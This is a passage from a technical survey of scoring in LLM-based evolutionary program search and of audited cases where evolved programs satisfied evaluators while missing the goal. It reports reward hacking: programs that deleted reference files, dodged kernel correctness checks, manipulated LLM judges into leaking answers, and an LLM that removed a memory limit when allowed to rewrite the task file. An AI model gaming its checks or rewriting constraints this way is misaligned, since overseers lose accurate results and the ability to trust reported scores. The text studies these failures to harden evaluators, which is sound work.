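These tasks favour the method because they allow few possible behaviours and the obvious score misleads the search. But 100 pass-or-fail tests have about 10³⁰ possible score vectors, so a search could produce new ones indefinitely without solving the task. Somebody also has to decide what counts as different behaviour. If the measure includes irrelevant details, such as the spaces a program prints, the search will explore those.

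MAP-Elites, the grid method that AlphaEvolve draws on, combines novelty with a score. How much the score matters depends on the descriptors, the traits that the user chooses for the grid, such as program length or running time. Two descriptors with ten ranges each give 100 cells, while six give a million. With a million cells, an LLM-based search with a few thousand candidates would place nearly every program in an empty cell, so the score would hardly matter.

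Variety alone doesn't explain which searches succeed. In the experiments by Geiger and colleagues, down-sampling under ε-lexicase made the population less varied, but the results were usually as good or better. The comparison of 15 LLMs described earlier also found no benefit from more novel candidates. Variety helps when the search would otherwise get stuck, and when the different programs contain parts of a better solution.

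### Several scores in LLM-based systems

Romera-Paredes and colleagues relate FunSearch's clusters of programs with identical scores to lexicase, because both methods use the separate results. Clustering protects programs with lower means less than lexicase does. If an island held 50 programs with C's scores and one with A's, FunSearch would put them in two clusters, so the 50 would not crowd out A. But FunSearch still picks the cluster with the higher mean more often, and at a temperature of 0.1 it would pick C's about 148 times as often as A's. With all three programs present, lexicase would pick A twice as often as C.

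AlphaEvolve accepts any number of scores. An example prompt gives the LLM an image classifier's accuracy, a second measure based on its prediction errors, and the average of the two. Novikov and colleagues write that optimising several scores often improves the one the user cares about. They suggest that programs with different strengths also differ in structure, so a prompt containing several of them may lead the LLM to more varied ideas.

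None of their published experiments tests this claim. They switched off five parts of the system in turn: the reuse of earlier programs, the context in the prompt, the evolution of the prompts themselves, the ability to change whole files and the use of stronger LLMs. They did not compare searches with and without the extra scores. The claim is plausible and comes from people with long experience of the system, but the size and reliability of the effect are unknown.

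The second score in AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication search has a clearer use. It is the share of starting points that reach the lowest number of multiplications. Suppose two programs both get down to 49 multiplications, one from 2 per cent of its starting points and the other from 20 per cent. The second score ranks the 20 per cent program higher because it is more reliable. One success is enough for the final result, so reliability is useful only if reliable programs are more likely to lead to one that gets down to 48.

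GEPA, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues tested, chooses parents from the Pareto set over individual test instances. Its developers reported in 2025 that this did better than always building on the candidate with the best average score. They were evolving prompts for LLMs, so the result may not carry over to programs.

Cheng and colleagues used GEPA on programs, with 100 rounds per run and three runs per setting. They say GEPA succeeded on four problems whose evaluators return many results because it uses those results separately. With GPT-5 writing the programs, GEPA had the best average on all four. With Gemini 3 Pro, it led on one, tied with OpenEvolve on another and did slightly worse than OpenEvolve on the other two. The systems also differ in their prompts and in how they filter candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Pareto selection.

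GEPA's filter caused problems when scores were noisy. GEPA tests each new program on a small batch of instances and runs the full evaluation only if the program improves on its parent there. On a network simulation in which the same program could get a different score each time, GEPA rejected 89 to 97 per cent of proposals. All three of its runs with GPT-5 ended at 68.97, the same score as the human-designed program, while OpenEvolve averaged 92.24. Apparently no real improvement got through the filter. Random subsets did not cause this problem in the experiments by Geiger and colleagues, probably because a population of 500 contains many relatives of any good program, so one unlucky sample matters little.

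Separate results can also help the LLM directly, without affecting selection. Cheng and colleagues varied the information in the prompt for a task in which programs schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable. The best program reduced costs by 7.7 per cent when the prompt gave only the total cost, by 13.0 per cent when it gave the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2 per cent when it gave a full breakdown of every scenario. They conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting. The experiment covers only one task, but it suggests that a short list of the worst scenarios can be more useful to an LLM than a total or a complete record.

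### Graded and pass-or-fail scores

A set of pass-or-fail tests can work like a graded score if the tests differ in difficulty. A program that passes seven out of ten tests then ranks above one that passes three, and the score vector also records which tests each program failed. If all ten tests depend on the same function, programs that lack it would probably fail all ten, and the extra tests would add nothing.

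Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scores and advise against giving every invalid program a zero, because an invalid program may contain a good idea and one small mistake. They also tested letting OpenEvolve repair failed programs. In the table-reordering task, one candidate exceeded its 600-second limit, but after the repair it finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of its run. In a task on scheduling database operations, repairing a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. These two cases don't show how often a repair is worth the extra evaluation.

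The size of the penalty matters when an evaluator gives invalid programs partial credit. In the circle-packing example, the candidate with an oversized small circle had a total of 2.55, compared with 2.5414 for the valid packing. The small circle overlaps each of its four neighbours by about 0.0086. If the evaluator subtracts the total overlap, the invalid candidate scores about 2.516 and ranks just below the valid one, where it might still serve as a parent. With a penalty below 0.0086, the invalid candidate would rank first. Keeping validity as a separate score avoids this risk, because the search can then use invalid programs as parents without returning one as its result.

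A graded score can also be misleading. Cheng and colleagues describe a search for a fast way to spread the parts of an LLM evenly over several processors. The winning program relied on placing the parts in a zigzag pattern. When this pattern first appeared, it brought no gain and sometimes made the balance worse. The improvement came later, when the search used the pattern at several stages of the program. A rule that kept only immediate improvements could have discarded the idea.

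### Present quality or value as a parent

Most evaluators measure how good a program is now, but the purpose of selection is to find programs that will lead to better ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, estimates an agent's potential from the test results of its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the test tasks and its descendants average 45 per cent, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55 per cent. Selection based on descendants' results would favour the second agent, even though its own score is lower.

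Results from descendants arrive late, and the search has to run evaluations to get them. The results also depend on luck and on how often the search has used the parent. The average for an agent with two descendants is much less reliable than for one with 50.

Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, propose a measure that is available at once. They worked with CALM, a system that trains its LLM during the search by rewarding it for good programs. Their method, search-value credit, rewards the LLM for a program according to

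r = v · a · w.

Here v is 1 if the program is valid and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the search keeps the program and 0 otherwise, and w is an estimate of how likely the selection rule is to use it as a parent. CALM mainly draws parents from the ten best programs, with probability inversely proportional to rank, so the best has a 34 per cent chance and the tenth 3.4 per cent. A program outside the top ten can still earn a reward, because CALM sometimes chooses a second parent whose description differs from the first's.

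CALM keeps any valid program whose score differs from the scores of all the programs it already holds. As a result, 91 to 94 per cent (depending on the task) of the programs it kept in these searches were no better than their best parent. It also rejected 8 to 30 per cent of the programs that improved on their best parent, because it already held a program with the same score.

Yuan and colleagues compared six set-ups on four optimisation tasks, with seven runs each and 2,000 programs per run. They also gave the trained LLMs a fixed set of prompts and counted how often the resulting program beat its best parent, which measures the hit rate directly. The table shows three of the reward schemes on the two tasks where they made both measurements. Lower costs are better.

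| Reward scheme | Hit rate, travelling salesman | Final tour cost | Hit rate, vehicle routing | Final route cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM's original reward | 2.9% | 6.216 | 7.7% | 9.17 |
| Search-value credit | 8.7% | 6.193 | 13.1% | 8.92 |
| Extra reward for the strongest programs | 12.6% | 6.216 | 13.8% | 9.01 |

The third scheme produced the most immediate improvements, but search-value credit had the best final results on both tasks, as one would expect if value as a parent differs from present quality. The evidence is weak, however. The differences between the two schemes' final results were small enough to be due to chance on all four tasks. In the orienteering task, where a route has to collect as much prize money as possible, the LLM without any training did best.

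Yuan and colleagues also found that search-value credit predicted which programs later became parents better than CALM's original reward did. This is unsurprising because the credit formula contains the selection rule. Search-value credit was not clearly better at predicting which programs would have descendants that set a new record. The estimate w describes how often a program is likely to be used, and a search can use a program often without benefiting from it.

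### Ranking by many objectives

When nobody is sure which score best represents the goal, a search can combine many. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, did this in a search for programs that solve 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the solver has to find values that satisfy all of them. The goal was a solver that works on large problems, but testing on them is slow, and good results on small problems do not guarantee good results on large ones.

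An LLM wrote new scoring formulas, called objectives, as the search went on. In the end there were 42 objectives and 414 solver designs. The search combined the objectives as follows:

1. Each objective ranks all the designs, with rank 0 for the best.
2. Kendall's τ measures how well each pair of objectives agrees.
3. Each objective gets a weight proportional to max(m, 0) · 0.9ᵃ, where m is its median agreement with the others and a is its age in rounds.
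4. The consensus score of a design is the weighted average of its ranks, divided by the number of designs minus one. Lower scores are better.

An objective that tends to disagree with the rest gets no weight. Weight also falls with age, so a ten-round-old objective with a median agreement of 0.6 gets about 0.21 before scaling, while a new one with a median agreement of 0.5 gets 0.5. Every ten rounds, a separate LLM agent reviews the objectives and can raise or lower their weights.

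Zhang and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones. For each solver, they measured the largest number of variables at which it solved more than half of 100 problems. Every search started from a solver that scored 453 on this measure.

| Objective used in the search | New designs | After 56 designs | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus with review | 166 | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without review | 166 | 905 | 905 |
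| One expert objective, first run | 166 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| One expert objective, second run | 166 | 640 | 640 |
| One graded objective written by an LLM | 62 | 905 | 905 |
| Share of problems solved at 320 variables | 62 | 453 | 453 |

In the last row, the score was too easy. The starting solver already solved most problems with 453 variables, so a score based on problems with 320 variables had little room to rise, and the search made no progress.

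The results do not show that consensus finds better solvers. Two runs of the single expert objective, with identical settings, produced the best result and one of the poorer ones. Most other methods had only one run, so the differences between methods could be due to luck. The fastest solver also came from the expert objective. On new problems with 2,560 variables, it needed a median of 497,000 steps, compared with 655,000 for the leading solver from the consensus search. The original solver, after separate tuning, solved fewer than half of these problems within 25 million steps.

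Consensus corrected one serious error in the expert objective's ranking. The expert objective predicted performance at 2,000 variables from results on small problems. It ranked one design second because the design's results up to 320 variables fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly, although nobody had tested it on larger problems. Consensus ranked the same design 172nd. The two rankings were otherwise very similar, with a correlation of 0.96, so the other objectives helped mainly by catching a few designs that the expert objective overrated.

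Agreement among objectives is a poor guide when they share a fault. If 30 of the 42 objectives relied on predictions from small problems, they would agree and receive most of the weight, even if the predictions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is more likely to matter when one LLM writes all the objectives. The review is meant to correct this weakness, but the reviewing agent used the same LLM. When Zhang and colleagues applied the review's adjustments, nine of the ten leading designs stayed in the top ten.

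## Reported cases of programs that satisfied the evaluator and missed the goal

Searches sometimes return programs that score very well but don't do the task. These failures usually come from one of four faults in the evaluator: a missing constraint, a measurement error, a result that the candidate can influence, or too narrow a range of test inputs. Some cases combine two.

### Missing constraints

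GenProg is an early system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes random edits and favours the versions that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to use it to fix a program that sometimes sorted lists wrongly. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

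A correct sorter must also return the same numbers it received, but the tests did not check this. For the input 3, 1, 2, they would have accepted a list containing only 1. Anyone looking at the output could see that the program was useless. Lehman and colleagues write that better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led GenProg to real repairs.

Cheng and colleagues met the same kind of gap in their task of spreading the parts of an LLM over several processors. These parts are sub-networks called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Some experts are busier than others. An operator who runs such a model on many graphics processors (GPUs) has to decide how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. The goal was to spread the work evenly and to compute the placement quickly. The evaluator measured the computing time and a balance factor,

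average load per GPU / highest load on any GPU,

which is 1 when all GPUs are equally busy. With loads of 100, 100, 100 and 300, it is 150 / 300 = 0.5.

The search achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts, which would leave about eight in use in a model with 256. The balance factor doesn't reveal this because it compares the GPUs with one another and doesn't measure how much of the model they are running. A count of the experts in use would reveal it. Cheng and colleagues changed the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert. The real improvement was in speed. The zigzag program described earlier has the same balance factor as the existing programs, 0.66, but takes 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for the fastest of them.

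### Measurement errors

An evaluator can check the right quantity and still get it wrong. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In the first one they attempted, the goal was a function f that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x)·f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

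The upper integral measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by t. Mathematicians already knew a function that reaches about 0.37 and had proved that none can exceed 0.411.

The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. Numerical integration usually uses a function's values at a limited number of points. If a function has narrow spikes at those points and is almost zero elsewhere, the estimate comes out as if the function stayed high between them.

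The proven limit exposed the error, since any score above 0.411 had to be wrong. Most practical tasks have no such limit. Georgiev and colleagues write that, if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. For such a function, the overlap changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so an evaluator can find the minimum exactly, apart from rounding, by calculating a finite number of sums.

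A function can look irregular without being an exploit. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve found a step function with 50,000 steps that is very hard to plot. The function raised the best known value from about 0.902 to 0.961, where the theoretical maximum is 1.

Georgiev and colleagues use the term "leaky verifier" for an evaluator that checks a condition only approximately. For instance, if a function must never be negative, a check at 1,000 points can miss a dip below zero between two of them. In one problem, the score depended on the last place where a function changes sign, and closer to zero was better. They tried both a fast, leaky verifier that used ordinary computer arithmetic and a slower, reliable one that used exact fractions. Where the function is almost zero, rounding in the fast verifier can hide a late change of sign and make the score look better than it is.

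A more careful measurement can give a lower but more reliable score. In another problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so Georgiev and colleagues divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that stayed entirely inside the corridor. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their estimate of 1.84 but above the 1.77 they estimated for the better of two earlier designs.

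Measurement errors can also give a correct program too low a score. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle with three guards, who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, and three doors, which hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. A program is allowed to ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. The goal was to find a logical strategy for getting the best prize. The evaluator used inexpensive LLMs to play the guards and averaged the winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

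AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules, but it earned only $83 on average because the LLMs playing the guards often got its complicated questions wrong. Later programs reworded the questions, and finally raised the average to $110 by manipulating the LLMs into abandoning their roles. Comments in the evolved code showed what the programs were doing. The evaluator had given its highest score to a program that got around the puzzle rather than one that solved it.

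### Results that a candidate can influence

In other GenProg experiments, the goal was again to repair a program, and the score depended on how closely its output matched the correct outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the evaluator gave a perfect score when it had nothing to compare the output with. Every other candidate evaluated after the deletion therefore got a perfect score too.

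In February 2025, a related fault discredited the main claim that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had made for its AI CUDA Engineer. The system uses LLMs and evolutionary search to write kernels, short programs that carry out individual calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. The goal was to produce the same results as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, in less time. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both. Sakana AI announced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations, and published more than 17,000 that it described as verified.

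Because the kernels were public, outside programmers were soon able to test some of them and found that the speed-ups were not real. One reported a threefold slowdown where the company had claimed a gain. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the company should have stopped to think when two runs of its own benchmark gave wildly different results.

Sakana AI apologised and published its own explanation. The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the check for correct output. The company also reported other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper. In September 2025 its researchers criticised existing benchmarks for loopholes and a lack of variety in their tests, and introduced robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.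 They still reported kernels that beat PyTorch on the new benchmark, so the failure of the first claims doesn't mean the method cannot produce faster kernels.

When an evaluator includes an LLM, programs can also raise their scores by manipulating it. Georgiev and colleagues set up a game in which programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program gained 1,000 units for each correct answer, and lost one unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point and ten each time it put a simple question to an LLM with access to the function. The researchers wanted programs that asked informative questions. Early programs did this, for instance by asking whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the LLM sometimes revealed the whole function, and the best of these differed mainly in how quickly they got it to do so.

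Georgiev and colleagues changed the rules so that the LLM could answer only "yes" or "no", with any other reply counting as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the LLM still got many answers wrong. The final programs did better than programs without access to an LLM, though less reliably than hoped, partly because of cost. They tested each program on about 100 hidden functions to keep lucky or specialised programs from scoring well. One evaluation therefore took hundreds of LLM calls, so they could afford only very inexpensive models, which made wrong answers more likely.

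An LLM can also change the rules of a task if the search lets it rewrite the file that contains them. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks was to place AI models on GPUs at low cost without exceeding the GPUs' memory. When the LLM could rewrite the whole file, it removed the memory limit. In another task, a program had to plan how to send data to several destinations in different clouds at the lowest cost. Some candidates cut the cost by 90 per cent by not sending all the data. In the main comparison, none of the search systems matched the human-designed plan on average, so a 90 per cent saving is implausible.

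Cheng and colleagues recommend letting the LLM edit only the part of the program that it is supposed to improve, and allowing full rewrites later if the search needs more variety. Restricting edits protects a memory limit set elsewhere in the file. The failure in the data-transfer task happened both because the evaluator did not check that all the data arrived and because the candidate could change code that it should not have been able to edit.

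### Test inputs that are too narrow

In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square in every row and column uncovered. A simple arrangement for an n by n grid uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 here. The minimum is 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues wrote a prompt requesting a program that constructs such arrangements for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36.

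AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal whenever n is a perfect square. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of them on other values of n, it was only sometimes optimal. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works for every n, and the score did not reward finding the general one. The researchers suggest testing all values of n next. The program answers the original question, because 2,025 is 45², but it doesn't do what the prompt asked, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the goal.

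Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in their task of scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines. Programs evolved with only one pattern of machine availability in the evaluator did worse on new patterns. A more varied set of patterns reduced the problem. In both this task and the tiling problem, the programs did well on the evaluator's tests without using any trick, but those tests covered only part of the intended task.

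### Unstated constraints in everyday use

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes scorer exploits as part of the normal work of using AlphaEvolve and calls them a "frequent failure pattern". The researchers gave 11 university mathematicians access to the system for three months, interviewed them and recorded more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 per person. In one exploit, the program returned a new type of list with its own definition of length. This was possible even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, because the evaluator still has to interpret whatever a candidate returns.

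The mathematicians usually knew what they wanted to find but had more trouble stating all the conditions that a valid answer had to meet. One participant's record shows a series of short experiments, each with a slightly different set-up, before any that ran for days. Because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, participants judged the results mainly by how the score progressed and by pictures of the mathematical objects. One of them said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

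A conversation about a geometry problem shows why the conditions are hard to get right. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible. A score that counted only the hyperplanes in complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. Partial credit for cutting most of the edges would have helped, but the participant said that cutting 99 per cent is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for every missed edge.

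As with the overlapping circles, invalid solutions win if the penalty is too low. If the score is the number of hyperplanes plus 0.01 for each missed edge, five hyperplanes that miss 50 edges score 5.5 and beat a complete solution with six. Such a penalty is not a programming error, and a user may notice that it is too low only when incomplete solutions start to win.

Bäuerle and colleagues also worked with mathematicians and other experts inside Google DeepMind, who spent many months learning which hidden constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a new problem took no more than a few hours on average. Both can be true if the months go into learning how the system behaves and the hours into applying that knowledge. Georgiev and colleagues blame inexperience for their failure on the overlap problem, the first one they tried.

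AlphaEvolve's interface uses an LLM to check each new set-up for known weaknesses before the search starts. Participants found this helpful, but exploits remained common. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have only limited evidence for how well such tools work. Their participants also had no strict limits on computing, so they could easily restart a flawed search. Someone who could afford only one long run would have to find the missing constraints beforehand.

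### What case reports can show

One well-documented case proves that a particular failure can happen, and often shows how. The expert-placement case, for example, is reason enough to pair a balance factor with a check that all experts are in use. But case reports can't show how often evaluators fail, because they leave out the searches in which nothing went wrong.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a collection of "greatest hits". The collection does not show how often searches produce such anecdotes, because the total number of searches is unknown. Ninety submissions would be 9 per cent of 1,000 searches but only 0.09 per cent of 100,000. Some of the anecdotes describe solutions that were better than the researchers had expected, or that resembled those found in nature, rather than failures.

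Published cases overrepresent striking failures, because an empty list that passes a sorting test is more memorable than a slightly inaccurate simulator. Lehman and colleagues also note that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the fault and continue without publishing it, so the total number of failures could be much larger than the literature suggests.

Spectacular failures are also easier to detect. Researchers became suspicious when a score exceeded a mathematical limit or many broken programs suddenly got full marks. An exploit that made a program seem 3 per cent better would look like an ordinary success. As calculated earlier, a large search is likely to find even a rare gap in the evaluator, but the resulting score may still be plausible.

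The more systematic reports indicate only roughly how often exploits occur. Cheng and colleagues describe exploits in four of their ten tasks, but their main comparison included 18 runs per task, so the exploits could have occurred in a few runs or in many. Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits frequent but do not say how many of the 2,300 experiments had them. Measuring the rate would require checking every program in a complete set of search results, including the unremarkable ones, with a held-out test.

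## Audits of search results with independent tests

In an audit, researchers rescore the finished results of many searches with held-out tests. Two such audits, published in 2015, examined automated program repair. Researchers have since audited LLM-based searches as well.

### Repairs that failed their own tests

By 2015, three repair systems had strong reported results on large C programs. GenProg, the evolutionary system in two of the cases above, repaired 55 of 105 defects. AE, which searches without randomness, repaired 54 of the same 105. RSRepair, which makes random edits without evolving them, repaired all 24 defects that its developers chose. A repair, or patch, counted as a success if the patched program passed the available tests.

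Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran each patch on the original tests and called it plausible if every output was right. They then checked which plausible patches were correct, meaning that they removed the defect. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The table counts the defects for which each system produced at least one such patch. Its last row shows a system that Qi and colleagues built for comparison.

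| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches failed the tests that were supposed to have approved them, but faults in the testing code had hidden this. Some of the defects GenProg tried to repair were in the PHP interpreter, and the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP. GenProg ran this script with the patched interpreter and checked only part of the script's exit code. That part was zero, which signals success, even when the interpreter crashed. Of 196 PHP patches, 167 failed when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, and 137 of 155 patches produced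 wrong output.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of the program or making it stop early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature also removed the failure. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow sometimes raised a false alarm. No test checked that it raised an alarm for a real overflow, so the patches deleted the check and reopened a known security hole.

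Kali, the comparison system, can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. For each defect it patched, it had at most about 1,700 candidates to choose from. It still matched AE and did slightly better than GenProg, so there is no sign that evolution contributed anything on these defects.

Qi and colleagues judged correctness themselves. For every GenProg or AE patch that they called plausible but incorrect, they also wrote a test that exposes the remaining fault, so others can check the verdict.

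Qi and colleagues also repeated the searches that had produced incorrect patches, using repaired testing code and the additional tests. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After Qi and colleagues added two more tests to catch these, GenProg found no patches, correct or incorrect.

One likely reason is that GenProg could hardly ever construct a correct patch. The possible edits of a later system, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of these patches. The score also gave little guidance because most defects caused only one test to fail, so a half-finished repair usually scored no better than the original program. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found a similar outcome on 224 defects in Java programs, where automatically generated tests could change the patches but did not turn incorrect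 ones into correct ones.

### Two test suites for each program

The programs in that audit came with whatever tests their developers had written. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues studied the effect of the tests under more controlled conditions. They collected 998 faulty programs from students on an introductory course. The six assignments were tiny, such as finding the median of three numbers, and each had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other, which covers every branch of a correct solution.

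Smith and colleagues used GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) to repair the programs with the instructor's tests, then ran the patched programs on the held-out, generated tests. Each tool made 62,240 attempts. GenProg produced a patch in 26 per cent of them and RSRepair in 31 per cent. Every patch passed all the tests used to find it, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75 per cent of the held-out tests. Each held-out suite has only six to ten tests, so the median patch failed about two.

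Many of these programs had failed a lot of their tests before repair, and for those 75 per cent was an improvement. Among programs that had already passed most of their tests, repair was at least as likely to break something as to fix it. An evolutionary search usually builds on its best programs, so for most of a run it is changing programs that already pass most of their tests.

The choice of tests also affected the result. When the tools used only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the instructor's tests, their patches passed fewer held-out tests on average. Patches found with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches found with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that the origin of a test suite matters, and that some ways of generating tests may suit repair better than others. The two groups of patches were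 evaluated on different held-out suites, so part of the difference could arise because the instructor's tests are harder to pass.

The students' own corrections overfitted too, although the students saw only how many tests their program had passed. The tools did not do significantly better. Overfitting can therefore occur without automated search, when somebody revises a program until it passes a fixed set of tests.

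### Private tests and validation sets

Organisers of programming contests often judge the final entries on inputs that contestants haven't seen, and these inputs can serve as a second test. The EvoTrace records described earlier include ten problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored each program that had set a new best public score in a run, using the private tests. The table compares each run's starting and final programs by AtCoder's performance rating.

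| Framework | Cases scored | Private rating rose | Private rating fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Pelleriti and colleagues report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. The counts above give three, but a second table in the paper, which lists more results for some frameworks, gives two, with EvoX at 3 of 10 and OpenEvolve at 3 of 9. The threshold for overfitting is also very low, at a loss of one rating point. EvoX's three losses were 1, 3 and 45 points, and only three of the 30 cases lost more than 200 points.

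Those three losses were large, however. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, even though its public score had risen. On another, OpenEvolve lost 1,995. With so few runs per problem, luck may explain why one framework gained and another lost. The private rating rose in only 9 of the 30 cases, which is perhaps more telling. Even when a higher public score did no harm on the private tests, it usually brought no improvement.

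A similar gap appears when an AI agent develops machine-learning models. The agent trains many models and compares them on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains how the agent can gradually adapt to the examples in this set, so that the chosen model does worse on new data than on the validation set.

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues measured how the method of choosing a final submission affects agents' results on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), the agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the researchers chose the final submission by test score instead of validation score. The agents had therefore produced better models than the ones they submitted. The figure overstates what a better selection rule could recover, because choosing by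 test score also favours models that were lucky on the test.

*AIRA_2* attributes the gap to two causes. Agents that report their own validation scores can inflate them, and the same validation set both guides the search and decides the final choice. A separate data set for the final choice would address the second cause. Addressing the first requires the evaluator, not the agent, to calculate the score, as in the circle-packing example.

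### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

In October 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM published *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, an audit of 600 runs. They compared three search methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times on each task, with GPT-5 mini writing 200 candidates per run. For comparison, they had the same model write 8,000 programs per task, each independently and from the task description alone.

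Two of the tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, are mathematical. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks come from the collection that Cheng and colleagues used. PRISM is about serving LLMs efficiently, Cloudcast is about sending data to several clouds at low cost, and the third is about scheduling database transactions so that they finish early.

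On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample. It had scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions. A companion paper from September explains how this passed. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, describe an evaluator with three workloads of 100 transactions each. The score is

1,000,000 / (1 + total finishing time).

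The evaluator checked that a schedule contained no duplicate transactions, but not that it included every transaction. A schedule with one transaction per workload passed this check and finished in 46 units of time, which gives a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, took 227 units and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions and scored 4,973. This false result was harder to recognise because it looks like an ordinary 13 per cent improvement over EvoX's score.

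In the September paper, the researchers kept these scores to make their results comparable with earlier work, and described the flaw in an appendix. For the October paper, they removed the scores. They went through each run in order, reran any program that would have set a new record, and accepted the record only if the program scheduled every transaction. This took about six executions per run instead of 200. They applied the same rule to the independent samples. AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02, OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

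The records also show how an exploit spreads. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced. The simple formula for false acceptances leaves out this inheritance effect.

Few runs ended this way. The table shows how often a run's best program failed the audit.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
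|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Incomplete schedules | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that send no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Programs that serve 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The audit found no exploits in the two mathematical tasks, where the evaluators check the output themselves. On PRISM, a filter on the share of requests served kept the false winners out of the published comparison. Without the filter, the best of 40 runs would have been a false winner for all three methods.

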